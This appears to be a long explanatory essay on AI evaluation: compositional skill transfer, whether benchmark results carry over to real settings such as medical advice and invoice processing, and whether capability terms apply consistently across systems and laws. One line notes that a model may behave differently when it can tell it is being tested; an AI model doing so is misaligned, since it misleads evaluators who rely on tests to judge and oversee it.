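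Training the model on single operations often improved it at those operations but helped little with sequences. Training it on sequences improved it at sequences and generally preserved or improved its performance on single operations. The difference was greatest when the model had to work along several branches and combine the results. Every copy of the model could do the separate operations in that task almost perfectly, but the copies trained on single operations soon fell to nearly zero on the whole task as it grew longer. He and colleagues found the same asymmetry in two other small models on mixed sequences, and in a pilot study where a model had to call several software tools.

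They give two reasons: errors compound over a long task, as in the calculation with 20 steps, and the parts may come up in different situations midway through a task than they do separately. For example, the invoice model might have to carry a running total from one page to the next. Suppose only one in 1,000 of the separate additions in its training and tests starts from a carried total, but every long invoice requires one such addition. A model that always gets these additions wrong and the rest right would score 99.9% on separate additions and 0% on long invoices.

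He and colleagues turn this into a bound:

chance of failing the whole task ≤ *C* × *ε*

Here *ε* is the error rate on single operations, measured on the training mix of situations. Each situation has a ratio, which is the average number of times it comes up in a correct run of the whole task divided by its share of the training examples. *C* is the largest of these ratios. For the carried total it is 1/0.001, or 1,000. With an *ε* of 0.1%, the bound on the failure rate for the whole task is 100%, so the excellent score on separate additions doesn't guarantee any success on the whole task. If the training mix had exactly matched the situations in a 20-step task, *C* would be 20, and an error rate of 1% per operation would limit failures on the whole task to 20%.

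Transfer from wholes to parts is easier to explain. If a mistake in the first operation always ruins the result, a model that completes most sequences must get most first operations right. But this guarantees accuracy only in the kinds of situation where sequences begin. The theory describes what could happen in the worst case. It shows why good scores on parts can't rule out failures like those in the experiment, but it doesn't prove that unfamiliar situations caused them.

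Training on short versions of a task also has limits. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions with two or four facts. Its failure rate fell from 70% to 25% on four-fact questions, but only from 81% to 74% on eight-fact questions. Another version, which had more training and was also trained on questions with six and eight facts, failed 36% of the eight-fact questions.

Even showing a model examples of a task's parts in the prompt does not always help it do the whole task. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models, most of them now old, tasks such as replacing two words with their opposites and swapping their order. Adding more examples of the separate operations usually lowered accuracy on the combined task. The models often matched the question to one kind of example and performed only that operation.

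### Success without the expected parts

A system that succeeds at a whole task may also lack the subskills that a person would use for it. On Bamboogle, Llama 3.3 70B answered 71.2% of the whole questions correctly, but it got both steps right on only 67.2% when asked them separately. So on at least 4% of the questions, it reached the right answer without being able to answer both steps. It may have learned some of the final answers directly, as someone might know when the speaker of a famous line died without being able to name him.

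An and colleagues report a more extreme case. Granite-3.3-2B solved 83% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, but correctly answered only 11% of the separate questions about extracting quantities from text. A person has to pick out the numbers to solve such problems. If the separate questions were good tests, the model must be solving the problems in some other way. But they may have been poor tests, since a language model wrote them and some may have made little sense outside the original problem. The two scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

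This matters to the bookkeeper if conditions change. A model might get a supplier's totals right because it has memorized what the usual order costs. It would then fail when the supplier raised its prices, and the model's earlier successes would have given her no reason to expect that.

### Do leading models still have these gaps?

Most of these experiments used small or old models, but in 2025 Alazraki and colleagues ran a preliminary test on models from OpenAI and Google. One of these models got 94% and 98% of the separate steps right, but only 67% of the whole questions.

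Hu and colleagues provide the most recent evidence, from September 2026. The four strongest models they tested were GPT-5.4 and members of the Gemini family. With correct prerequisites, these models got 80% to 83% of cognitive steps right. Without correct prerequisites, GPT-5.4 scored 24 points lower and the Gemini models 35 to 37 points lower. Errors in earlier steps therefore still greatly reduced strong models' accuracy, at least on tasks with images and video.

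None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. The mathematical results that OpenAI released in October show that long chains of reasoning are no longer a general barrier. If a model got each step of a 1,000-step proof right 99.9% of the time and never noticed its mistakes, the whole proof would be correct only about 37% of the time. A system that checks and repairs its work can do much better. The October results make it likely that the gap on two easy steps has shrunk, but someone would have to run AgentCoMa on the newest models to find out by how much.

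### Is there a right way to divide a task?

An and colleagues accept that a question can have several valid decompositions. When they had two language models divide the same questions, an average of 3.7 of the five most frequent bottlenecks matched. Most of the differences were between closely related skills, so the choice of model didn't matter much there. But two language models may divide questions similarly for reasons that have nothing to do with how the tested system works.

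The choice also affects what counts as a fault in the final step. Hu and colleagues call the score a model gets when given correct prerequisites its "intrinsic" capability, but that score depends on their graph of prerequisites. If the graph leaves one out, mistakes in it will count against the final step. A more detailed graph could attribute the same errors to a different step.

For many purposes, a division only needs to be useful. The bookkeeper can buy a better scanner or give the model a calculator, so separating reading from adding is useful to her even if nothing inside the model matches that division. She can check whether the division works by changing one part and seeing whether the totals improve.

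Sometimes the way a system is built determines how to divide its task. In Mohsenvand's worksheet system, an ordinary program fixes the steps, and he checked every view the model can receive. Every step therefore occurs in a situation he tested, so success on the parts establishes success on the whole, provided the program works.

The bookkeeper could get some of the same benefit by having the model copy each charge into a spreadsheet that does the adding. If the model's errors were independent, it would need to copy each charge correctly about 99.7% of the time to meet her standard of 97% on invoices with 12 charges. She could test its copying charge by charge, using the same mix of handwriting and layouts as her real invoices. If the model goes straight from the page to a total, she will have to test it on whole invoices.

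## Whether test results carry over to the setting of use

Suppose the model totals whole invoices correctly in the vendor's laboratory. The bookkeeper still has to decide how far that result applies to her office, where several people will share the model and suppliers redesign their forms without warning.

Evaluators disagree about how far test results carry over to the setting of use. Some think that only a test in that setting is informative, because a seemingly unimportant change can turn success into failure. Others think that a well-designed general test can predict results in many settings, as ADeLe's ability profiles did with moderate accuracy on unseen benchmarks. Which view is right determines whether every firm needs its own pilot or can learn a good deal from tests that others have run.

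### What can differ

Psychologists say a test has ecological validity if it resembles the circumstances in which people will use the ability. The table gives invented examples of how an invoice test might differ from those circumstances.

| What can differ | In the test | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Clean scans of printed invoices | A crumpled invoice that someone photographed with a phone |
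| Tools and instructions | A calculator and a prompt that the vendor refined for weeks | No calculator, and a prompt that a clerk wrote in a minute |
| Length | One invoice per session | Sixty invoices in one session |
| Users | An engineer who knows what the model needs | A temporary worker who forgets to attach the second page |
| Stakes | A wrong total costs nothing | A wrong total costs money, and a dishonest supplier may try to cause one |
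| Review of the output | The model's first total counts | The bookkeeper checks every total above $5,000 |

A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

Some of these differences could make results better in the office than in the test. Checking the large totals, for example, should catch some of the model's errors.

Time and cost can differ too. According to O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first on a general index that combines nine sets of tests. It averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and took more than four minutes to begin answering. The bookkeeper's specification allowed two minutes per attempt, so if the model paused that long over an invoice, it would run out of time before it began to answer. She could choose a faster setting, but the index score would not apply to the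 model at that setting.

Good figures for the effect of tools and instructions are harder to find. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026), agents failed far more often with weak instructions and loosely described tools than with better ones. But the tests used software from the author's own company that tried to make the agents fail, and language models scored the results, so the study doesn't show how often agents fail in ordinary use.

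### Describing the setting before testing

Three recent proposals from the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) at Virginia State University are meant to help organisations work out what they need to know before they choose a test.

Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, describe a way to turn the concerns of people in a workplace into things that an evaluator can observe. They call it context specification. Their example is a publicly owned rail operator that wants to use AI to rank job applicants, along with a chatbot that answers its personnel staff's questions about them. The process has four stages:

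1. Gather information about the setting. The operator has 1,000 employees and is hiring controllers across 20 regions, quickly and for posts that affect safety. It intends to use the tool only before interviews.
2. Ask people what matters to them and give each concern a name. Evaluators interview personnel staff, hiring managers and senior leaders. "Is this tool creating rework for my staff, or actually saving time?" becomes a question about productivity. A worry that employees will lose important skills becomes one about over-reliance.
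3. Write a "Context Brief", which links each concern to signs that evaluators can look for. It also separates questions that a test on a computer can answer from those that require watching people at work.
4. Use the brief to design a pilot and to decide whether to adopt, expand or withdraw the tool.

The third stage is the most useful for deciding where to test. Holmes and colleagues point out that a ranking tool can influence staff through the order of the list as well as its scores, because busy people may pick from the top. The operator could check the quality of the ranking by running old applications through the tool, but would have to observe staff to find out whether they read past the first ten names.

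*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a paper from a 2026 conference, makes context specification the first of six stages. In its example, people at a school worry that teachers and students will defer to a chatbot instead of using their own judgement. Evaluators define this concern, then plan how to detect it, perhaps by looking for changes in how carefully people review the chatbot's material. They then run the tests, relate the results to the original concern, explain them to the school and keep monitoring. Each stage produces a document that the next one uses.

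*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes FRAME, a shared testing service, so that organisations don't each have to build their own. Large panels of people would use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and describe how they relied on them, adapted them or gave up on them. A "metrics hub" would turn these results into regular indicators of how useful and how frustrating each system is. FRAME would also measure the variety in how people phrase requests and act on the answers, which benchmarks usually remove. Schwartz and Waters call this variety "user entropy". They present FRAME as a complement to benchmarks, so they don't hold that only tests in use are informative.

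These proposals help an organisation decide what to measure more than they help it predict what it will find. A brief can include only what somebody thought to mention. The rail example also doesn't show that having a brief would improve an operator's decisions.

### Medical advice for the public

The best evidence that the setting matters comes from a randomised experiment in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

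The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine themselves in these scenarios. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
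| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people using models were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and they were worse at naming a condition.

The models lost some accuracy because they didn't have all the facts. In conversations with participants, they mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In nine of those, the user never mentioned further symptoms.

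An even larger loss came afterwards. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but only about a third of the final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in people's final answers. People were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

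The models were also inconsistent. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

All three models date from 2024. A current model might ask better questions and make fewer wrong suggestions, so these figures shouldn't be applied to current models without a new experiment. The experiment also differed from real use because its participants weren't ill. Someone with a real headache knows how it feels and has more reason to read the advice carefully.

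Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the problem. They first gave the models medical licensing exam questions on the same topics. The models scored higher on these questions than with people in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, but the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. They then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The tested models did better with these simulated patients than with real people, and the results were only weakly correlated.

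These results are strong evidence against using exam scores to predict how well the public will do with a model, but weaker evidence against general tests as a whole. The exam questions never required a model to get information from someone who leaves things out, or to explain its advice so that a worried person would follow it. A general test of those skills might have predicted the results much better.

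### Simulated diagnosis

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a test that resembles a doctor's work more closely than an exam does. Exam questions usually provide all the relevant facts, but in this simulation Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians had to ask questions and order tests to get them. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

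The simulation therefore matched the part of practice in which a doctor decides what to find out next. It also put an estimated price on each test, so a system that ordered every test would look expensive. But EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. The cases were also already documented, so the simulation left out the problem of patients forgetting to mention symptoms, which was a large part of the problem in the Oxford experiment.

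The physicians' test conditions also mattered. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, says they were right only 22% of the time without textbooks or internet searches. It adds that specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases, so 36% is probably a poor estimate of how well a hospital would do. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

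The two medical studies are compatible because one tested whether members of the public could get good advice from a chatbot, while Microsoft's tested whether a system could work through a documented case. A hospital that wanted to give MAI-DxO to its doctors would learn more from Microsoft's study, but it would still need to find out what the doctors did with the system's suggestions.

### One model on three tests

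Another way to look for the effect of the setting is to compare one model's scores on tests ranging from exam questions to paid work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the following results for Fable 5.2.

| Test | Score | What the graders look for |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 74.2% | The right answer to a difficult question from one of many academic fields |
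| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | A change to a program that the people who maintain it would accept |
| Remote Labor Index, at high effort | 41.3% | A finished freelance project at least as good as a paid professional's |

The tests differ in subject, task length and standard of success as well as setting, so the 33-percentage-point gap between the exam and workplace scores can't be attributed to setting alone. Easier questions would raise the first score, and judges who accepted slightly worse work would raise the third. Bean and colleagues kept the scenarios the same, so they could attribute the drop in their experiment to the users.

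For someone who wants to use Fable 5.2 in place of a freelancer, the Remote Labor Index is the most informative of the three. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the index uses real projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and that human judges compare each result with a professional's. Even so, its results can still go out of date. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center later reported 15.8% for Fable 5, with better software around the model, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026.

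An average over many kinds of freelance work may still be a poor guide to one particular job. The research group Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and applied the standards it sets for its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. The paper also suggests several reasons why benchmark scores can be higher than performance at work. For example, benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test.

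Epoch also publishes a general index of AI capabilities, which we can compare with results on its own tasks. In October, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index, ahead of Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), but the two models were level on Epoch's tasks. There were only 11 tasks, so this small difference may not mean much. More importantly, in November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of the general index.

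A general index can therefore help a firm choose which model to try first, but it doesn't show whether that model is good enough, because that depends on the firm's standard, which isn't part of the index.

### What a user can do with a model

The claim that a model can identify a condition is different from the claim that people can identify it using the model. In the Oxford experiment, the models on their own identified the condition in 94.9% of trials, but most people who used them failed to name a relevant condition.

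A claim about what users can do with a model needs extra details, such as who they are, what training they have had and how much time they get. Such a claim does not imply that the model helps them, because people may be able to do a task with a model and still do it better without one. In the experiment, some people named a relevant condition after consulting a model, but the odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group. Evaluators need a control group to find out whether the model helps.

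Expertise doesn't always solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and the AI alone did better than either group. A reviewer can make results worse by changing correct answers. Suppose a model gets 90% of invoice totals right, and a bookkeeper corrects half of its errors but also changes 2% of its correct totals. Together, they will get about 93% right (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5). If she changes 10% of the correct totals, they will get only 86% right, and the firm would do better to use the model's totals without her review.

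A user can do things with a model that the model can't do alone. For example, a model might be able to write every part of a piece of malware but always fail to fit the parts together. An inexperienced programmer who couldn't write any of the parts might still be able to assemble them. A safety test of the model by itself would miss this danger.

What people can do also depends on which version of a model they can access. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for approved organisations. A biologist with access to Mythos may get an answer that Fable would refuse to give.

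These refusals can also change a model's ranking. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, but dropped significantly when refusals counted as failures. The first ranking is more relevant to customers whose product switches to the older model after a refusal, and the second to customers whose product doesn't.

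### Why a test can never match its setting completely

Even a pilot in the bookkeeper's own office would differ from her later work. If she runs it in November, the invoices and the date will be different in December. The date itself has no effect on how a model reads a page, so she can ignore that difference unless her suppliers add year-end discounts in December, which the model has never processed.

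An evaluator needs an account of what the task demands and how the system meets those demands to decide which differences between the test and the setting of use she can ignore. For example, a blurred scan matters more if the system reads every figure, and a price rise matters more if it relies on remembered prices.

Testing every combination of conditions instead would rarely be practical. Suppose the bookkeeper thinks of ten features that might matter, each with two versions, such as printed or handwritten. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and testing 100 invoices for each would take 102,400 trials. If each feature had the same effect regardless of the others, she could test one starting combination and then change one feature at a time, which would take only 1,100 trials. But that assumption could easily be wrong, since a blurred scan may do little harm to print but make handwriting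 unreadable.

It can be hard to know which features of the setting of use a test needs to match. In Bean and colleagues' study, the exam questions matched the medical topics, and the simulated patients also matched the form of a conversation. Either test might have seemed close enough to someone who thought medical knowledge was the main difficulty, but neither reproduced how real people described their symptoms and responded to advice.

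Testing a system in use still leaves the question of whether the results carry over. Schwartz and Waters plan to use substitute tasks where the real ones could harm participants, so someone will have to judge whether the substitutes are similar enough. Even if a pilot uses no substitutes, another firm relying on it has to judge whether the two workplaces are similar enough.

Both sides of the dispute therefore depend on knowing which differences between the test and the setting of use matter, and people know more about this for some tasks than for others. The bookkeeper can list most of the things that make an invoice hard to read, so a general test and a short pilot might be enough for her. A health service that wants to offer patients a chatbot knows much less about what could go wrong in their conversations, so it should test the chatbot with patients before relying on it.

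## Whether one capability word can mean the same for every system

A health service can test two chatbots with its own patients and choose the better one without deciding what "understanding medicine" means. But a regulator can't test every system in every setting, so she needs words that apply to many systems. If she writes a rule for systems that can reason, developers have to know whether it covers theirs.

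People who want a shared vocabulary often borrow it from human psychology. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes scoring AI systems and a sample of people on the same ten cognitive faculties, including reasoning and attention, to show where a system falls below the human median. Sceptics reply that systems built differently may not have the same set of distinct abilities. The same test can also measure different things in two models. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that a prompt meant to measure how uncertain a model is may, in another model, measure only refusals to answer.

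### Do human groupings hold in models?

Teachers treat mathematics as one ability partly because pupils who do well in one mathematics exam tend to do well in the next. In *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in language models. They collected the scores of more than 80 models on 37 benchmarks and sorted the benchmarks by the human ability each seemed to test. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They used a clustering program to group the benchmarks that ranked models similarly, then compared those groups with the ones based on human abilities.

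Larger models tend to do better on everything, so the study analysed models of different sizes separately. The table shows some results for 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

| Human ability | Did its benchmarks rank models similarly? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | Yes | GSM8K and MATH: 0.86 |
| Coding | Yes | HumanEval and MBPP: 0.78 |
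| Understanding a text | Mostly | OpenBookQA and RACE: 0.88 |
| Common-sense reasoning | No | PIQA and SIQA: 0.06 |
| Working in several languages | No | Flores and TyDiQA: 0.26 |
| Summarising | No | The three benchmarks fell into three groups |

PIQA is about physical common sense and SIQA is about social situations, so a small model's good performance on PIQA is almost no evidence of how well it would do on SIQA.

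The groups also changed with model size. The benchmarks for applying knowledge formed two groups for the smaller models, but only one among 30 models with 10 to 20 billion parameters. In these larger models, the benchmarks for understanding a text no longer formed a single group. A word that names one ability in a small model may therefore name several in a larger one, or the reverse.

This is useful evidence, but Zan and colleagues didn't give the benchmarks to people. They assumed that people who understand a text well can usually summarise it too, and the same benchmarks might have fallen into separate groups in a human sample as well. Language may also explain part of the result for summarising, since two of the three benchmarks are in Chinese and one is in English, though the two Chinese ones were also in different groups. There were too few models above 20 billion parameters for a stable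 analysis, so the groupings may not hold for today's leading models.

The factor analysis by Ilić and Gignac also departed from a human grouping. They expected one factor for reading and writing and another for subject knowledge, as in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, their final model merged the two.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. In people, the figure is typically 40% to 60%. The samples aren't comparable, so the difference doesn't show that models have more of a general ability than people do. Krakauer's models came out over several years, and the later ones were better at everything. A sample of children aged five to fifteen would give a similar result, because the oldest would do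 best on every test. On a slightly different set of benchmarks, the figure dropped to 64% for models released after September 2024, but there were only four of them.

### Scoring models on a human scheme

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores systems on ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got the full 10% for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 3% for speed and 0% for storing new long-term memories.

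An uneven profile doesn't show that human ability words are wrong for AI systems, since doctors can use ordinary words to describe the uneven profile of a person with amnesia. Uneven marks *within* an ability are harder to fit into the human scheme. On the hearing tests, GPT-5 got all the marks for recognising speech and none for phonetic coding, which includes saying whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. A person who could write down everything she heard could normally do that too. If models can have one skill without the other, we learn little about either from a single mark for "auditory processing".

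The total also depends on how the ten marks are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates it with averages that penalise weaknesses to different degrees. A geometric mean, for example, would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because one of its ten marks is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and recommend reporting the whole profile, since a system with 90% of the marks and no long-term memory would still be badly impaired.

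They also regard search tools and very long prompts as workarounds that hide poor memory. That makes sense if "memory" should mean the same for an AI system as it does for a person. But a firm that wants a model to find last year's contract has no reason to care whether the model remembered it or looked it up.

### When a human test shows understanding

Passing a test may also show less about a model than about a person. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that an exam can test people's understanding of a concept with a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one or two questions will expose it.

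Their argument can be put in symbols. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks every possible example or definition as valid or invalid. Let *c* be the correct interpretation and *H* the set of interpretations that people might hold. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which the following is true:

if *f* is in *H*, and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*

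A person who answers every keystone question correctly must therefore understand the concept. But a model's interpretation may lie outside *H*, so it could agree with *c* on every keystone question and differ elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin's fake villages.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. That condition is stronger than necessary. Suppose a model accepted only haikus with an even number of letters. No person would make that mistake, but an exam containing a real haiku with an odd number of letters would still catch it. A human exam fails only when a model can misunderstand the concept and still answer every question correctly, and evaluators who know how models go wrong can add questions to prevent this.

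To measure how often models have potemkin understanding, the researchers tested seven of them, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They misclassified about 28% of the examples, which is reported as 0.55 on a scale where guessing would score 1. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't.

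The main weakness is that no people took the same tests. Mancoridis and colleagues show examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept surely wouldn't make, but students do sometimes recite definitions they can't apply. The researchers partly addressed this by also requiring several correct classifications before crediting a model with understanding, but its later answers were only modestly better under this stricter requirement. A human comparison could still change how bad the failure rates look. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), every model tested accepted 69 altered definitions. One of the alterations only removed the words saying that an interaction was between a user and a system, and the researchers thought people would also find such changes hard to spot.

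Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested both models and people on finding tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes needlessly. Only eleven people did this task. On the hard version with pictures, people working from memory scored 0.88 out of 1. Across all versions, people scored about 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had such a record, yet several scored near zero on the hard picture version.

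Remembering was therefore the hard part for people. The researchers think the hard part for the models was manipulating the information, but much of the difficulty may have been in reading the picture, because GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the image. Either way, a low score on this test of "working memory" would mean something different for a model than for a person.

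Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to judge their own examples in a separate conversation. Inconsistency ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, on a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance. This measure doesn't depend on human tests, but a model can be consistent without understanding a concept, because it can apply the same wrong idea every time. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, studied ten models, most of them newer, and found that the more consistent ones also repeated more of the medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed.

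### What "AI research" measures

The term "AI research" has a different problem, because there is no standard human test for it and companies measure it in several ways. The claim that AI can do AI research matters because this ability could lead to what Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet.

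Four measures from 2026 seem to give very different answers:

- **Code written.** Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on a company filing.
- **Work led.** Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, by the ratings of Anthropic's own models. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself*, explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.
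- **Human involvement.** At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in October.
- **Choice of experiments.** In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks. It designed the experiments and a fixed coding agent ran them. It used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 experts.

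These results don't conflict, because a person can decide what to build and have Claude write all the code. Claude can therefore write over 90% of the code while leading only 26% of the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found this division of labour in about 400,000 coding sessions, where people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The same division also explains how AI could write most of Google DeepMind's production code while people were involved in 88% of the changes.

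The 88% figure for Google DeepMind and the 26% figure for Claude can't show which company has automated more. One company counted code changes and the other counted research work, and Claude had supervision even when it led. Subtracting 88% from 100% therefore doesn't give a share of research done by Google DeepMind's AI alone that can be compared with Claude's 26%. *TasteVal* is different again, because its result could be true even if no company let a model choose an experiment.

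A measure can also be ambiguous on its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in a project. It reports that Claude "matched the human's judgment" 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If "matched" means that Claude chose the same step, the figures don't show whether its other choices were better or worse. If it means that Claude's step was at least as good, Claude was already a useful adviser.

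Speed leaves more room for real disagreement. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Both companies could be right about themselves, but anyone who says AI is greatly accelerating research at *all* the leading companies has to explain Google DeepMind's report.

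The amount of code engineers write is a poor guide to how fast a project moves. 金融界 also reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If writing code used to take half of a project's time, producing it instantly would only double the project's speed, because choosing experiments, waiting for results and working out what they mean would still take as long as before.

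### Capability words that trigger duties

The choice between such measures matters more when a capability word appears in a law. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition compares models with other models rather than with people, but it doesn't specify which abilities count, or what to do if one model leads in mathematics and another in biology.

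Read literally, the definition also sets a standard that changes over time, so it could cover a model this year but not next year just because better models had appeared. That may suit a regulator who worries about unfamiliar risks from the newest systems, but it is less useful to one who worries about a particular danger. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is no safer after a competitor releases one that helps more.

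The Act partly avoids these problems by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can check the number of operations from their own records, but it only roughly indicates what a model can do. In a June proposal for American rules, Anthropic (2026) used the same threshold, along with a minimum for a company's AI revenue or research spending. It acknowledged that dangerous models may come to need less computing, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. Such a threshold would require legislators to specify which capabilities they meant.

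Companies also have their own thresholds. In November, Anthropic said it was close to one that concerns drastically faster progress, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). That threshold depends on the pace of progress, so the share of code that Claude writes doesn't establish whether Anthropic has reached it. Someone has to judge what pace counts as "drastic" and how fast progress would have been without AI. Nobody can observe how fast it would have been, and this is especially hard to estimate if the company also bought more computers that year.

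OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was more specific. One of its triggers was achieving a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. This gives a baseline and a multiple, which outsiders could at least debate using figures, but it doesn't define how large an improvement counts as a generation.

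### Stipulate, revise or drop the term

One response to these difficulties is to define the word for a particular purpose. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a procedure from Wallach and colleagues that starts with all the meanings people give a term. Evaluators then choose one that suits their purpose and design a test to fit it. Cognitive scientists who study "mathematical ability" may want a meaning that lets them compare models with people, while an engineering firm may care only whether the answers are correct.

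Stipulating a definition is the best option for a rule, because developers can find out in advance whether the rule applies to them. But the definition has to be written carefully. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that even the detailed definition from Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't specify whether a system must act on its own initiative or need only perform when prompted.

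Defining a word in one document may not determine how people understand it elsewhere. A company that meets a narrow legal definition of "reasoning" can still use the word in its advertisements, where customers will understand it in the ordinary sense, so the double use that LaCroix and colleagues describe could continue.

Researchers can instead revise a term as evidence comes in. If performance on physical and social common sense continues to diverge in larger models, reporting two scores instead of one would be sensible. But letting a rule follow the latest research automatically is risky, because a company's duties could then change without any decision by legislators. Companies near a threshold would also have a reason to favour revisions that put them below it. Legislators can avoid this by naming a dated version of the definition in the rule and keeping it until they adopt another.

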